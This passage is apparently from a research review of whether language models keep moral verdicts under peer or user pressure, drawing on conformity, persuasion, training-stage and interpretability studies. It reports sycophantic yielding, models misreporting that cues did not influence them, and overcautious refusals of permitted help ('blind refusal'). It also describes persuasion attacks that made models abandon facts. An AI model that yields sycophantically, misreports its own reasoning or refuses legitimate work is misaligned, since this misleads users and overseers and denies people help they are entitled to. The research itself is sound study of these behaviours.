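For the experiment on majorities, Wang and Koch set up a discussion among four copies of the same model. One copy gave its answer and reasons, the other three argued for positions the researchers had assigned to them, and the first copy answered again. In the hospital dilemma, the first copy might answer 5, after which one of the others would argue for 5 and two for 2. The researchers left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because sampling its answers at every turn would have been too expensive.

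They counted the agent as conforming if the probability of its original digit fell below 50%.

| Model | All three peers agree | One disagrees | Two disagree | All three disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.4% | 8.7% | 8.6% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 10.1% | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 17.0% | 11.4% | 8.8% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | 60.2% |
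| Phi-4 | 18.2% | 19.7% | 55.8% | 90.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 35.2% | 65.5% | 85.1% | 93.0% |

Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, the two weaker models, conformed more with each additional opponent. The five stronger models changed little until all three peers opposed them. Against a unanimous group, they conformed 41.5% of the time on average, compared with 91.5% for the weaker two.

These averages overstate the effect of opposition, because agents also switched from their original digit when everyone supported them. This happened 14.5% of the time in the stronger models and 25.9% in the weaker ones. Subtracting these rates leaves an effect of about 27 percentage points for the stronger models and 66 for the weaker ones. The difference between the two groups remains large, although two weak models are a small sample to generalise from.

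Four of the stronger models kept their digit more often with one supporter and two opponents than with three supporters. Wang and Koch take this as heightened resistance, but it could also result from how they measured conformity. Supporters could argue for other positions on the same side, so an agent that moved from 5 to 7 in agreement with them counted as conforming. An agent with three such supporters had more encouragement to move that way than an agent with one.

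#### The effect of an ally

The jump in conformity when a model loses its last supporter resembles findings in people. In Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, and one mild ally also made a large difference in the torture experiment. But Wang and Koch replaced an opponent with each ally they added, so there was also one fewer opponent, and the ally gave an argument as well as a vote.

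An ally doesn't always help a model. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions with a correct answer and showed them seven peers who agreed on a wrong one. When the wrong majority shared the model's group label, the models conformed 16.7% of the time. Adding an ally from the same group who gave the correct answer only reduced this to 16.4%. These peers gave answers without arguments, so the ally in the moral discussions may have helped mainly by giving the model a reason to keep its verdict.

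Resisting a group doesn't necessarily show good judgment. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) points out that a test with only mistaken peers can't distinguish a model that weighs their answers from one that ignores them. Tests that use dilemmas without a right answer have the same limitation. Wang and Koch see greater social independence in the stronger models, but those models could also have conformed less because they gave little attention to good arguments.

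### Extreme starting positions

Models were also less likely to change an answer that started far from the middle of the scale. In the discussions with peers, each additional point from the middle cut the odds of a changed answer to about a quarter of their previous value for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and to 43% for GPT-5.4-mini. These estimates adjust for the number of supporters and the probability of the starting answer. If a GPT-4o answer at position 5 had an even chance of changing, an otherwise similar answer at position 7 would have about a 6% chance. The two weaker models showed no clear effect.

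The ends of the scale may exaggerate the difference. An agent at 5 can move in either direction, while an agent at 7 can only move down. The label "strongly prefer" may also cover a wide range of preferences, so a model's preference could weaken considerably and its answer still be 7. The distance experiment gave less consistent results. A more extreme start went with significantly stronger resistance in only two of the eight models, and with weaker resistance in DeepSeek-V3.2.

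Even a reliable effect of extremity would not be evidence of conviction. A model can rate a trolley case 7 because one option saves more lives, or because it tends to use the ends of scales. The initial rating also depends on wording. Wang and Koch gave five models 16 dilemmas, each in its original wording and two rewordings. The preferred digit was the same across all three versions in only 50 to 75% of cases, although most of the changes were small.

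### When models move the other way

Pressure can also push a model in the opposite direction from the one intended. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models which of two groups of people to save from death. The groups differed in size and in one characteristic, such as age or wealth. Each model chose first with no cue, then with a cue favouring one group, and then with the matching cue favouring the other. The cues included a user's preference, an emotional appeal, a claimed survey and biased examples.

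On average, a cue shifted the rate of choosing a group by 15 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points when the researchers simply reran the same questions. Of the statistically significant shifts, 17.7% went against the cue, which the researchers call backfiring. Backfiring made up 10.5% of significant shifts on questions about social stereotypes but only 0.2% on everyday dilemmas, where the cues named values such as honesty or courage instead of groups of people.

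In one case, DeepSeek V3.2 had to choose between saving five young people and six old people. Without a cue, it usually saved the six old people. It saved the young people in five of eight trials when the cue favoured them, and in six of eight when the cue favoured the old. Eight trials is a small sample, but the example shows how opposing cues can push a model the same way.

Backfire rates varied greatly between models. When GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning, 75% of its significant shifts in the life-saving task went against the cue, while DeepSeek V3.2 almost never shifted against it. Vague hearsay, appeals to what a good assistant would do, and claimed surveys backfired most often. Across the models with optional reasoning, turning it on reduced the backfire rate from 24% to 9%.

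#### How far this resembles counter-conformity

The closest human parallel is Hornsey's finding that students with a strong moral basis for their view said they would be more willing to speak out when most of their peers disagreed. The claimed survey resembles the graphs Hornsey showed those students. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 responded significantly to the survey in nine of ten tests, and in eight of those it moved away from the majority. Cues also backfired more often when they opposed a model's existing preference (26.1% of significant shifts) than when they supported it (13.1%), as one would expect if opposition made models firmer.

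But that explanation doesn't fit the 13.1% of cases in which the models moved away from an option after a cue in its favour. GPT-5.2, for example, favoured the young more strongly whether the user preferred saving the young or the old. No peers were watching, and the models had no earlier answer to defend because the researchers measured their preferences with and without the cue in separate runs.

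People and models also differ in how their words relate to their choices. Hornsey's students expressed defiance in their intentions but not when they could publish their views. The models tested by Blandfort and colleagues changed their choices, but when asked afterwards, they correctly identified the cue and said it had not affected them in 78% of backfires. DeepSeek V3.2 was an exception and reported the effect in 92% of its few backfires.

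Some of the models' written reasoning suggests why they moved away. It often mentioned fairness or discrimination, and the researchers think models overcorrected for a bias they saw in the cue. A moral objection to favouring one nationality would be closer to conviction than a dislike of pressure would. However, GPT-5.2 backfired most when it produced no written reasoning. A model's account of its own motives is also doubtful when it denies an effect that the data show.

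Telling a model not to be sycophantic can also make it overcorrect. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that this instruction made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree with the user. The tests included preferences and debates as well as moral judgments.

Group labels can reduce a majority's influence even when there is no moral disagreement. Soffer and colleagues found that models adopted a majority's wrong answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a label, and 4.2% when the prompt assigned the model to Group Blue and the majority to Group Green. People responded similarly in a 1990 experiment, in which conformity fell from 32% to 8% when the majority belonged to another group. In both cases the majority lost influence but did not provoke counter-conformity.

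Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did find two significant moves away from the group, both in Claude models. In one, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose between "deserted" and "empty" in a sentence about an art gallery with hardly any visitors. It chose "deserted" 43% of the time when it answered alone, but only 2% of the time after five others had all chosen that word. A moral objection to the word seems unlikely to explain the change.

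## Subjects on which models do not move, and the training behind them

Models hold their answers much more firmly on some subjects than on others, but the firm subjects are not simply the moral ones. Training probably explains part of this pattern. A released model's tendency to yield on some questions and not others seems to form mostly after pretraining, though nobody has yet linked this to particular subjects.

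Models show little sign of keeping their moral answers better than their factual ones, as they should if moral content alone made verdicts firm. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, arguments made models give up about as many correct answers in security studies as in moral disputes. Kim and Flanigan write that misleading notes changed moral answers more often than factual ones in all nine of their models. Their published rates support this for only seven, and Llama 3.2 1B changed its factual answers about six times as often as its moral ones. Because the moral answers matched the labels no better than chance, neither pattern is good evidence about moral judgment. Models might still hold firm on particular moral subjects.

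### Political claims that models keep and give up

Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, gave four models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire on economic and social views. GPT-4 wrote a supporting and an opposing argument for each statement. The models rated each statement from strong disagreement (−2) to strong agreement (+2), then rated it again after reading an argument. Kaur averaged ten runs with different wordings of the prompt.

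Arguments against a statement moved the second rating by an average of 0.96 points for Command R, 1.06 for DeepSeek-R1, 1.43 for Mistral and 1.44 for Llama 3.2. In a further test, each model read an argument against whatever it had first answered. Kaur lists statements on which the answers were especially rigid or especially changeable:

| Rigid | Changeable |
|---|---|
| Our race is superior to others in many ways | Charity helps the disadvantaged better than social security does |
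| Nobody is naturally homosexual | Punishment matters more than rehabilitation |
| The state has no business in the bedrooms of consenting adults | A civilised society needs people who command and people who obey |
| Governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public | It is foolish to be proud of one's country of birth |
| Accepting discipline is the most important thing for children to learn | |

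Kaur also names pornography and child abuse as subjects on which models stayed rigid, and attributes this to safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Kaur did not compare models before and after safety training. Kaur also gives no rate for child abuse and quotes no statement about it.

The two columns do not separate moral subjects from practical ones. Many people see the choice between punishment and rehabilitation as a moral question, while a penalty for misleading businesses is partly economic policy. The models may have had higher certainty about racial superiority than about charity. Kaur did not match rigid and changeable statements for certainty or starting position, which can both affect how far a model moves. GPT-4 may also have written a weaker case for racial superiority than for charity,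 although Kaur checked the arguments by hand.

### Contested public issues

*MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) comes closest to an issue-by-issue study. It takes 107 contested American issues, and about a thousand human-written arguments for and against, from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues, and four more answered questions on ten issues that had divided the first five. Each question was neutrally worded and forced a choice between two positions. The models answered first without any arguments, then with arguments for one side, with a three-to-one mix, and with equal numbers for both sides. No user disagreed with the models, so the experiment measures openness to arguments rather than resistance to a person.

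The models' answers often depended on which arguments they had read. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on taking down historic statues, but it supported removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against. A single dissenting argument could undo the effect of the rest. Llama 3.1 405B always took the critical side after reading only criticism of the Affordable Care Act, but did so only 6.7% of the time when one argument in favour was added.

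All five models also kept their positions on some issues even when given one-sided arguments. Triedman and Shmatikov measure the models' openness on each subject by how far their answers move, counting only cases in which a model's most common answer reverses. By this measure, the models were most open on education and on law and order. These broad categories mix moral and practical questions, so the scores can't show whether the models are firmer on moral issues.

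The scores also don't separate a subject from the model's certainty about it. In 222 of 575 combinations of a model and an issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before reading any arguments. All five models did so on 21 issues. These included climate change and book bans but also golf and cheerleading, so a subject doesn't have to be moral for models to take the same side almost every time.

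### Torture and other human rights

No published experiment appears to report how firmly models keep to a judgment about torture when challenged. Triedman and Shmatikov name the death penalty and drone strikes among their issues, but not torture. This gap is unfortunate because the most direct experiment on conviction and conformity in people was about torture.

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) studied models' initial verdicts in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right in order to protect something else. The scenarios covered 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with minor and severe restrictions, in ordinary times, civil unrest and natural disasters. The researchers translated them from English into seven other languages. Eleven models said in a paragraph whether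 the government's action was acceptable, and GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse).

Models gave the least support to limits on freedom from torture, the presumption of innocence and recognition before the law. They gave more support to limits on property, movement and education. All the models endorsed limits on economic, social and cultural rights more than on political and civil rights. Samway and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to put freedom from interference above entitlements to resources, but they leave open whether this comes from the training text, post-training or something else.

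A low score for torture does not show that the score is hard to move. The names of the rights can also mislead. One scenario about freedom from slavery describes three months of compulsory community service with housing, meals and a small stipend, so whether a model accepts it reveals little about the model's view of slavery.

Samway and colleagues applied a kind of pressure by telling models to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average scores under these two instructions differed by 3.10 points, out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 with no instruction and close to 5 when told to defend authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 even when given that instruction.

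The results do not show how the torture scenarios were scored, and only six of the 144 scenarios concerned torture. A model that gave those six the lowest score and the other 138 the highest would still average (6 × 1 + 138 × 5) / 144, or about 4.83. Gemma's near-maximum average is therefore consistent with either holding completely firm on torture or giving way completely. The instruction also assigned the model a role, and a model that plays a role well may endorse views it would reject if a user merely disagreed with it.

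### Which everyday verdicts are fragile

Quarrels between friends and relatives are a useful comparison because few people would consider most of them matters of deep conviction. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* uses 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame. The researchers then had another model alter each post in eleven ways without changing the conflict.

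| Change to the post | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Minor edits, such as removing a sentence | 7.5% |
| A persuasion cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| A different point of view | 24.3% |

Depending on the model, 4 to 13% of verdicts varied when the input was unchanged, so minor edits had little or no effect of their own. Retelling the story in the third person had the largest effect, flipping 27.3% of verdicts. The share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points when the narrator reported that other people blamed them. It also rose, by 1.9 points, when the narrator insisted on having done nothing wrong, although that cue was intended to lower it.

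In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with the sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four now blamed him.

They conclude that instability is greatest in ambiguous cases, especially those where no norm was clearly broken. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time, although the paper gives 30.2% elsewhere. Verdicts that everyone was at fault flipped 50.6% of the time, compared with 29.8% for verdicts against the narrator and 8.9% for verdicts against the other party. As in Huang and Zhang's replays, verdicts that already varied without any changes flipped more often.

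Ambiguity may not fully explain why some verdicts flip more than others. The models blamed the other party in 55.6% of the original posts, and verdicts that flipped mostly moved to that answer. A model that generally tends to side with the narrator would rarely switch away from blaming the other party and would often switch to it, even if all the posts were equally ambiguous. The researchers compared kinds of verdict, not kinds of subject, so their results don't show whether verdicts on quarrels about infidelity are firmer than those on quarrels about wedding invitations.

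The question format also affected the verdicts. When the researchers gave models a post with no instructions and classified the free-form replies, the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Models tended to offer support and practical advice instead. Comparisons between subjects therefore need to use the same question format throughout, because a change in format could look like a difference in firmness.

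### Why results by subject are scarce

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a filter for choosing debate topics to measure how a model drifts toward a user over several turns. The filter rejects one-sided questions, such as whether murder should be illegal. It also rejects the death penalty, abortion and gun control, because models trained for safety consistently refuse to argue either side. This reasoning is sound, since a model that never takes a position can't drift from it, but it excludes some of the subjects on which people most often have moral convictions.

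Other experiments include serious subjects but combine their results. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. After ten rounds, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When one model used a persuasion technique on the other, such as supplying information, GPT-5's rate rose to 72.7%. These figures pool moral dilemmas with refusals, so a model that never changed its view of one dilemma could have the same rate as a model that yielded a little on all of them.

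A model that withstands one message on a subject may still give way later. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested models on five facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They chose each new message according to the model's last reply. In one approach, they got a model to agree that it and the user were friends, then argued that friends should trust each other about Spain's capital. Some models eventually accepted Barcelona as the capital.

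Sokol and colleagues looked for any conversation that would make a model give up or suspend one of five facts, so their results show that such conversations exist but not how common they are. Models released by February 2026 held out longer than those available in October 2025, but none of the facts held up every time. The five facts included no moral claims. A similar search on torture would show whether a model that keeps its verdict after one objection also keeps it after ten.

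### Subjects that developers single out

Developers can make a model firm on chosen subjects without giving it anything like a conviction. They might train it on many examples of rejecting child abuse and none about charity. Kaur offers this kind of explanation for the subjects on which models do not move. It can be tested, because it predicts that firmness should depend on which subjects developers trained the model on, not on how morally serious they are.

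AI companies publish some of their aims for how models should behave, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's 2023 constitution. According to *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the Model Spec ranges from firm limits, such as avoiding extremist content, to traits such as empathy and "rational optimism". In such documents, a rule against extremist content gives a model a position to hold, while a rule about presenting varied political opinions discourages it from taking one.

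A published rule is weak evidence of what a model will do. Ahmed and colleagues split the two documents and a set of rules from Google into 118 statements, then had a model write 20 test prompts for each statement. When a model from the same company judged the replies, Anthropic's followed the rules 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification.

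Some of the apparent failures came from the wording of the rules. One OpenAI statement about imminent harm asked for disclaimers and generic advice, so the judges marked down replies that explained how to perform CPR. The tests also measured whether a reply followed a rule, not whether the model kept its answer after an objection. OpenAI revises its document often, so researchers who want to explain a model's firmness by a published rule would have to find the version in force when the company trained that model.

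In the *MillStone* tests, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time, on reparations for slavery 74.4% and on abortion 37.8%. The other models almost never refused. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained Opus 4 to avoid giving political views. But the refusals disappeared when the prompt contained arguments, even equal numbers for each side. So if training did single out these subjects, it taught the model to refuse only when the prompt contained no arguments, and didn't make it firm on them.

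Refusals are a poor measure of moral resistance, because a model can decline to discuss abortion without having any verdict on it, and a model that condemns an act may still help with it. Researchers who count every refusal as a moral verdict the model has stuck to would conclude that models are very firm on the subjects where companies prefer them to say nothing.

### When yielding develops during training

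Most evidence about training comes from finished models, so it is hard to tell what each stage contributed. Huang and Cai avoided this problem by testing versions of models saved throughout training. They measured how much the flip rate rose after an opposing opinion.

In OLMo-3 7B, this measure of yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added data containing instructions near the end of pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until the model was trained on example answers, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded in its earliest saved version. Post-training lowered yielding in one OLMo-3 7B model and raised it in another that started from the same base. Across 29 lines of development, the typical change between the end of pretraining and the released model was 0.11.

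Results for another model family also suggest that post-training can increase yielding. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), Qwen-2.5-72B held its stance for an average of 1.77 out of five turns before instruction tuning and 1.32 afterwards. In debates, however, the tuned model kept its side for 4.90 turns, so the kind of task apparently mattered far more than the tuning.

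The more important result for explaining firm subjects concerns which verdicts a model gives up. Two models can yield equally often on average but on different questions. Huang and Cai recorded the effect of pushback on each of 240 accounts and called this record the model's item map. They then asked how well an earlier version's map predicted the released model's, beyond what they could predict from the earlier version's behaviour without pressure:

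I = 1 − SSE(profile + map) / SSE(profile)

SSE is the sum of squared prediction errors on accounts left out when fitting the prediction. The profile is the earlier version's pattern of answers without pressure. A value of 0 means its map adds nothing, and a value of 1 means the map removes all the remaining error.

Models at the end of pretraining had a median score of 0.03, and none scored above 0.31. Versions saved after preference training (training on preferred replies) scored between 0.78 and 0.97 in most of the recipes that Huang and Cai followed closely. High scores are expected for these versions because they had little training left before release.

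A fairer test compares models that share a base but have different post-training. For Tülu-3 8B, using its own version after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a sibling from the same base removed only 19%. An opposing opinion nearly always changed Hermes-3's verdict on the peanut cookies, but for Meta's model, built on the same base, it raised the probability only from 0.49 to 0.60.

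Post-training therefore seems to largely determine which verdicts a model gives up. This supports the idea that training makes some verdicts firm, but it doesn't show that developers chose which ones. Huang and Cai did not group the accounts by subject, and nobody would deliberately teach a model to give up its verdict on feeding peanuts to a friend with a deadly allergy. Which verdicts are firm and which are weak could be a side effect of training on other things.

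Five OLMo models were exceptions to this pattern. They went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and skipped the stage with example answers. For them, the version at the end of pretraining was a much better guide, with scores from 0.33 to 0.94. Much of the variation between accounts also has a simpler source, the model's pattern of answers without pressure, which explained a median of 71% of the differences in how far pushback moved its moral verdicts.

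### Training a model to argue about morality

Developers who want sound and steady moral verdicts could reward good moral arguments instead of listing forbidden subjects. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this with a small model, Gemma-4 4B, in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both duties in each. The model argued each case from five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism, and wrote eight answers each time. It then compared its answers in pairs, and training rewarded those it judged better argued.

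The training made the model sound more convinced. It used "must" and "should" much more often and made fewer concessions. Its verdicts also depended less on the order in which two options appeared. On 680 ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards.

The model did not become more independent of the person asking. The researchers used 1,391 advice posts to measure how it responded to the narrator's side of a conflict.

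| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Siding with whoever tells the story means supporting each person in a conflict when that person is the one describing it. The trained model did this almost as often as before training, and more decisively. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use the most convenient premise, which is usually the one in the user's message.

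Four worked examples in the prompt, without training, produced an even sharper contrast. They cut verdict changes caused by reordering to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. A model can therefore become better at resisting one influence and worse at resisting another. The researchers trained only one small model, with one run per version, and did not test pushback after a verdict. Still, the results give clear reason not to treat firm moral language, or a verdict that survives reordering, as a sign that a model will resist pressure from a user.

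### Whether a trained origin rules out conviction

A model's verdict may be a conviction even if a company trained the model to give it. Psychologists define moral conviction by how people see an attitude, not by where the attitude came from, and people learn their convictions too. Parents, schools and churches teach children that cruelty is wrong, and adults who took a course on animal welfare came to see eating meat in more moral terms. Anyone who dismisses a model's verdict on child abuse because it came from training needs a reason that would not also apply to convictions people learn from an ordinary upbringing.

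The reply removes an objection to conviction in models but supplies no evidence for it. Knowing how a verdict arose can still weaken the case that firmness makes for conviction. The value of that evidence depends on a ratio:

P(firm | conviction) / P(firm | training to keep this answer)

Suppose a model with a conviction about child abuse would keep its verdict under pressure 95% of the time, and a model trained merely to repeat that verdict would also keep it 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so seeing a model keep its verdict doesn't help us tell which kind it is. Firmness is more informative on a subject that training never singled out, because training to repeat a verdict can't easily explain it there.

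It also matters whether training gave a model a general judgment about cruelty or only a habit of rejecting certain requests. Similarly, a child who can only recite that stealing is wrong has learned less than one who recognises a new kind of theft. Claude Sonnet 4 may be an example of narrow learning. In English, it largely resisted the instruction to defend government authority, but its scores varied much more on the same scenarios in Chinese and Romanian. Samway and colleagues suggest that its safety training in English may not have carried over fully.

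Developers can train a model both to condemn torture and to describe its opposition to torture as a deeply held value. If the model learned both from the same set of examples, their agreement adds little evidence that it holds the value deeply. People also learn how to talk about their values, but researchers can at least compare a person's answers with years of behaviour that no single teacher planned.

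Huang and Cai's method could test how far training singles out subjects. Researchers would choose subjects that a developer's training examples cover heavily and others that they barely mention, and match them for certainty. With Y as the rate at which pushback makes a model abandon its verdict, they would calculate

effect = (Y after − Y before) on covered subjects − (Y after − Y before) on other subjects

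"Before" and "after" refer to post-training. A clearly negative effect would mean that training made the model firmer on the covered subjects than on the rest. The subjects should include torture and related cruelties that the training examples never mention, such as keeping a prisoner in constant noise. If training also made the model firmer on those cases, it would have taught the model something broader than a list of answers.

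## Whether models' firmness has the marks of conviction

Firmness under pushback is only one of the properties that psychologists associate with moral conviction. People also experience their convictions as independent of authority, as different from matters of taste or custom, and as obligations. Researchers have looked for something like most of these properties in language models, but nearly always in separate experiments on different models. Some models show some of the properties, but no experiment has found all of them in one model's verdict on one question, and none gives direct evidence of whether a model feels obliged to do anything.

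"Conviction" has two senses here. A dispositional conviction is a pattern in what someone says and does. They keep a moral judgment when a rule changes, apply it to everyone, reason from it and act on it. A felt conviction is the experience of being bound by a judgment of right and wrong. In people the two usually occur together, and psychologists ask about the feeling to predict the behaviour. Researchers can observe a model's behaviour, but their only evidence of a feeling is what the model writes.

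### Help with getting around unjust rules

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) report the closest test of authority independence in models. They gave models 1,290 invented requests for help getting around a rule. Some rules were just. The others had a defect: the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was unreasonable, officials applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords, and one request came from a journalist under authoritarian censorship. An automated check removed cases where the injustice was not obvious.

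Overall, 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests about defective rules and 4.2% of those about just rules. In the other defective-rule cases, they refused outright or offered only sympathy, general information or legal alternatives.

Pattison and colleagues call this blind refusal because they think the models treat all rule-breaking alike. But a model might also decline out of caution, since the workaround could hurt someone and the model can't check the user's story. Two of the published figures help to distinguish deference to rules from caution.

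- The researchers marked the requests that called for dangerous knowledge, such as how to defeat a security system. In the other cases, models still declined to help with 59.6% of the defective rules. They helped with about 40% of them, compared with about 7% of the just rules, so the status of the rule mattered much more when the request was safe.
- About 70% of the replies that gave no help mentioned a harm separate from the rule itself, such as physical danger. If this share holds for the defective rules, the models declined without mentioning any such harm in about 23% of those cases (0.30 × 75.4%).

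That 23% is the clearest evidence of deference. It is probably an underestimate, because human reviewers found that the model grading the replies reported separate harms too often. Caution may explain much of the rest, although a model can mention a danger and still refuse mainly because of the rule.

More than half of the replies that declined to help with a defective rule (56.5%) discussed whether the rule deserved obedience. A reply counted towards this figure if it treated the question as open, even if the model decided that the rule was sound, so the figure does not show that the models recognised an injustice and deferred anyway. The grading model also counted too many replies.

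The models differed greatly. The five GPT-5.4 versions helped with 8 to 11% of the requests about defective rules. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but also with 33.5% of the requests about just rules, so it was more permissive without being much better at distinguishing the two kinds of rule. Claude and Gemini distinguished them best, but no model often helped with requests about defective rules while rarely helping with those about just rules.

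Authority independence is about what a model judges to be right, but these figures measure what it will help with. A locksmith may think an eviction unjust and still refuse to break the landlord's lock for the evicted tenant. Researchers could separate the two by changing whether an act is legal, then asking a model for its verdict in one conversation and for help in another. If the model keeps its verdict but stops helping, it has its own standard and is acting cautiously. If its verdict changes with the law, it is deferring to the law. The evidence so far supports claims about how models act when a rule forbids something, but not about whether their moral verdicts depend on rules.

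### The same machinery for theft and bad manners

People distinguish moral wrongs from bad manners and foolishness. A model might too, and might even have separate internal machinery for moral judgment. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for such machinery in 14 small open models. They focused on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words in a text to the position where the model predicts the next word.

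Their method, activation patching, swaps a small piece of the model's activity between two nearly identical texts:

1. The researchers choose two phrases that differ by a word or two, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground", and add "is morally" to each.
2. They run the model on both and record how strongly it favours positive next words, such as "right", over negative ones, such as "wrong".
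3. They run the mocking version again, but replace the output of one head with what that head produced for the comforting version.
4. They measure how far the verdict moves.

If the verdict moves a long way, that head helps to carry the difference between comforting and mocking. The researchers repeated this for every head and calculated each one's share of the total:

share of head h = |effect of head h| / sum of |effects| over all heads

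They had already used other moral phrases to find the ten heads in each model that seemed most specialised for morality. They then tested these heads on 227 new pairs of phrases, which five people had sorted without knowing the intended categories. Eighty pairs were moral, and 107 involved another standard, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip) or etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party). The other 40 described things, such as a harvest.

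These models seem to use largely the same components to judge cruelty, carelessness and rudeness. The ten heads' share of the effect was no larger on the moral pairs than on the other normative pairs, whereas heads specialised for morality should have had a larger share on the moral pairs. The ratio of the moral share to the other share was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it did not. Disabling the heads also weakened the models' preference for the better phrase about as much for prudence and manners as for morality.

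The models could still tell the kinds of judgment apart. When Liga and colleagues had them complete "is a matter of", the models chose the same standard as the human raters 81 to 92% of the time. The distinction also had a small effect on their verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the internal signal linked to moral words weakened the preference for the better phrase by 2 to 11% on moral pairs, and by less or not at all on other pairs. Some models also distinguished better from worse more sharply when a driver left a child's seatbelt unfastened rather than their own.

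Moral categories are more prominent in research on larger models. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each of the five concerns in moral foundations theory, such as care or loyalty, they averaged a model's internal activity over scenarios about that concern and subtracted its average activity over scenarios of another kind. This gave them a direction in the model's internal activity for each concern. In all seven models tested before post-training, the five directions distinguished Reddit posts relevant to these concerns from posts about social norms. The separation was weak in some cases, and the researchers measured it at the layer of each model where it was greatest.

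Yu and colleagues then strengthened or weakened these directions while the models answered a moral questionnaire. The answers shifted as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of a model and a moral concern. This is consistent with the results on attention heads, because a model can represent that a question is about loyalty and still use general-purpose components to decide what is right.

#### What shared machinery leaves open

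Neither result settles whether larger chatbots treat morality as a separate domain. Liga's team used models with no more than 14 billion parameters and had them complete short sentences rather than converse. The form of the answer also mattered. When the models had to choose between two options labelled A and B, only six of the 14 models were affected more on moral pairs by disabling the ten heads than by disabling any of 20 random sets of ten.

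Internal components are also easy to mislabel. The researchers had labeled some patterns of activity as moral because the patterns distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones, but they responded mostly to the word "morally". They were almost as active for a meaningless sentence that applied the word to a harvest as for a sentence about cruelty.

The results are even weaker evidence about people. Some psychologists think moral judgment is a domain of its own, while others see it as one use of a general ability to evaluate conduct. If the second group is right, people make moral judgments with general-purpose mental processes and still have moral convictions. A woman might use the same processes to judge a theft and a rude remark, yet regard only the theft as wrong everywhere, whatever the law says. Shared attention heads are therefore evidence against a dedicated moral mechanism in these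 small models, but not against a dispositional conviction.

Neither team put a model under pressure. A useful next step would be to weaken the signal that marks a question as moral and then have a user object to the model's verdict. If moral verdicts became easier to overturn while verdicts on manners did not, then classifying a question as moral would be helping to keep the model's verdict firm.

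### Reasoning that keeps the original answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text might play a similar role to the students' private answers in the torture experiment. If a model's reasoning still supports its first answer but its reply switches to the user's answer, the model looks rather like a person who agrees only in public.

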